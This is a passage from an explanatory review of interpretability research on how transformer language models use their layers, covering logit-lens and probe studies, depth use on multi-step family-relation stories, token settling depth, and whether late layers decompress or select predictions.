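Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, found a similar change of role in a small 12-layer transformer. Up to layer 10, a probe could identify the previous token fairly well, but its loss rose from 2.16 to 3.98 in the last two layers as the state shifted towards representing the next token. Kim then trained models in which one stack of layers stores the context and a separate stack reads from it and makes the prediction.

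The best design let every prediction layer read the finished output of the context stack. It predicted text better than an ordinary transformer with about the same computation at all four sizes, up to 327 million non-embedding parameters. A model can therefore benefit from processing the context fully before it starts on the prediction. But the prediction stack still needed access to many positions. Restricting it to the nearest 64 raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.40 in the two-stack models, so the prediction stack was not relying on a single vector that summarized the context.

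Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. This seems to conflict with the finding that extra layers go mostly to the middle phase. If all three phases grew in proportion, about two of every ten extra layers would go to the first phase, six to the middle and two to the last. OLMo2 is close to that split, but in Qwen2.5 almost nine of the ten go to the middle.

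The low use of later layers may result from how developers train models. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2026) reports that models use their depth more effectively when developers start training with fewer layers and gradually insert new ones in the middle of the network.

### Whether harder questions take more layers

Csordás and colleagues found no trend toward using more layers for harder mathematics problems or for factual questions with more steps. They measured how strongly each layer affected later computations and averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these effects. The average hardly changed with difficulty. If later layers built on intermediate results, questions with more steps should need more layers, which would raise the average.

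In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with short stories about families. In a two-step story, Ann might have a son, Ben, who has a sister, Cara, and the story would end with "Therefore, Cara is Ann's". The answer, "daughter", is a single token. The researchers used 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 steps and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

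In most small models, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer for stories of every length. In several larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to appear several layers earlier for easy stories. The researchers also changed one relation in a story and restored the original hidden states one at a time. In longer stories, information about the changed relation spread to other positions at earlier layers. So the models seem to handle longer chains partly by starting at earlier layers.

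This modest effect is compatible with the flat averages of Csordás and colleagues. They averaged over answers with several tokens, and later tokens tend to need fewer layers, so the averages could hide extra depth used for the first token. On the arithmetic problem, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 21, 42 and 49 in turn as depth increased, so at least in that model, the later layers do build on one another's results.

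Training can also strengthen a model's tendency to use more layers for harder problems. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they updated all the weights, harder stories clearly took more layers, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and solved the longer stories too, but the logit lens showed the answer at nearly the same layer regardless of difficulty.

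One result conflicts with the sharpening stage described by Lad and colleagues. In almost all the pretrained models, the logit lens gave family words a very high probability from around two thirds of the way through the layers, but in the last layers that probability fell and the distribution spread out. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answer ranked first for up to 50 percent of ten-step stories in intermediate layers but for only 10 percent at the output, where a run of underscores often ranked first. The researchers suspect that this was partly due to the unusual prompt format. In general, though, final layers may also correct overconfidence, so they don't necessarily sharpen every distribution.

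### When the top token stops changing

A simple summary of all this is the layer at which the leading token becomes final. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured it in six models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. If $\hat v_\ell$ is the logit lens's top token at layer $\ell$ and $L-1$ is the last layer, the settling layer is

$$\ell^* = \min\left\{\ell : \hat v_{m} = \hat v_{L-1}\ \text{for all}\ m\ge \ell\right\}.$$

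If the readings in five successive layers are "the", "positive", "negative", "positive" and "positive", the token settles at the fourth layer, even though "positive" was also the reading at the second.

Tokens settled late in most models. The share that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33 percent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B, and it was above half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled at 87 percent of depth, the 21st of 24 layers. The logit lens distribution usually narrowed well before the top token stopped changing. Its entropy rose at first, then collapsed around the middle of the stack.

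The value for Llama-3.1-8B may be low because the model tended to repeat itself under Hu's setup, which used plain text prompts and always took the most likely next token. One run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens may settle sooner than those in normal writing.

Settling depth also depends on the logit lens, which lagged far behind the trained lens throughout the middle phase described by Lombardo and colleagues. Late settling therefore shows when the winning prediction becomes readable by the unembedding, and the model may have favoured that prediction earlier in a form the unembedding could not read.

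### Decompression or selection

If the later layers decompress, an earlier state already determines the answer and they only convert it into token scores. If they select, several answers are still possible and the later layers add the information needed to choose between them.

For tasks with a fixed set of labels, selection is the better description. The model narrows its prediction to the label set before the leading label stops changing, and in ordinary text the distribution also narrows before the top token stops changing. Selection also fits the results of a study, described in *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), of prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Attention in the later layers largely determined whether the model gave the fact or the false statement, and the heads that favoured the fact worked mainly by suppressing the false statement. Strengthening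 two or three attention weights raised the share of factual answers from 4 to 50 percent.

For ordinary text, the evidence that the candidates are present from the start is weaker. In the models Lombardo and colleagues studied, the trained lens ranked the model's final prediction among its top five tokens at more than half of the positions after a single layer. But the lens could get some of these right just by learning which words tend to follow the current one, so we can't tell how many of the candidates come from the model's processing of the context.

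Selection also fails to describe answers that the model has to compute. In the arithmetic problem, nothing suggests that 49 is a serious candidate before the model reaches 42. The model also doesn't hold 49 in condensed form at that point, since the later layers still have to add 7.

Decompression best describes cases where the model has already reached the answer in a different form. When the labels for film reviews were "@" and "#", Llama2-70B first represented the sentiment in words, and later layers translated it into a symbol. Even in this case, the words and symbols competed until the final layers, so translation and selection overlapped.
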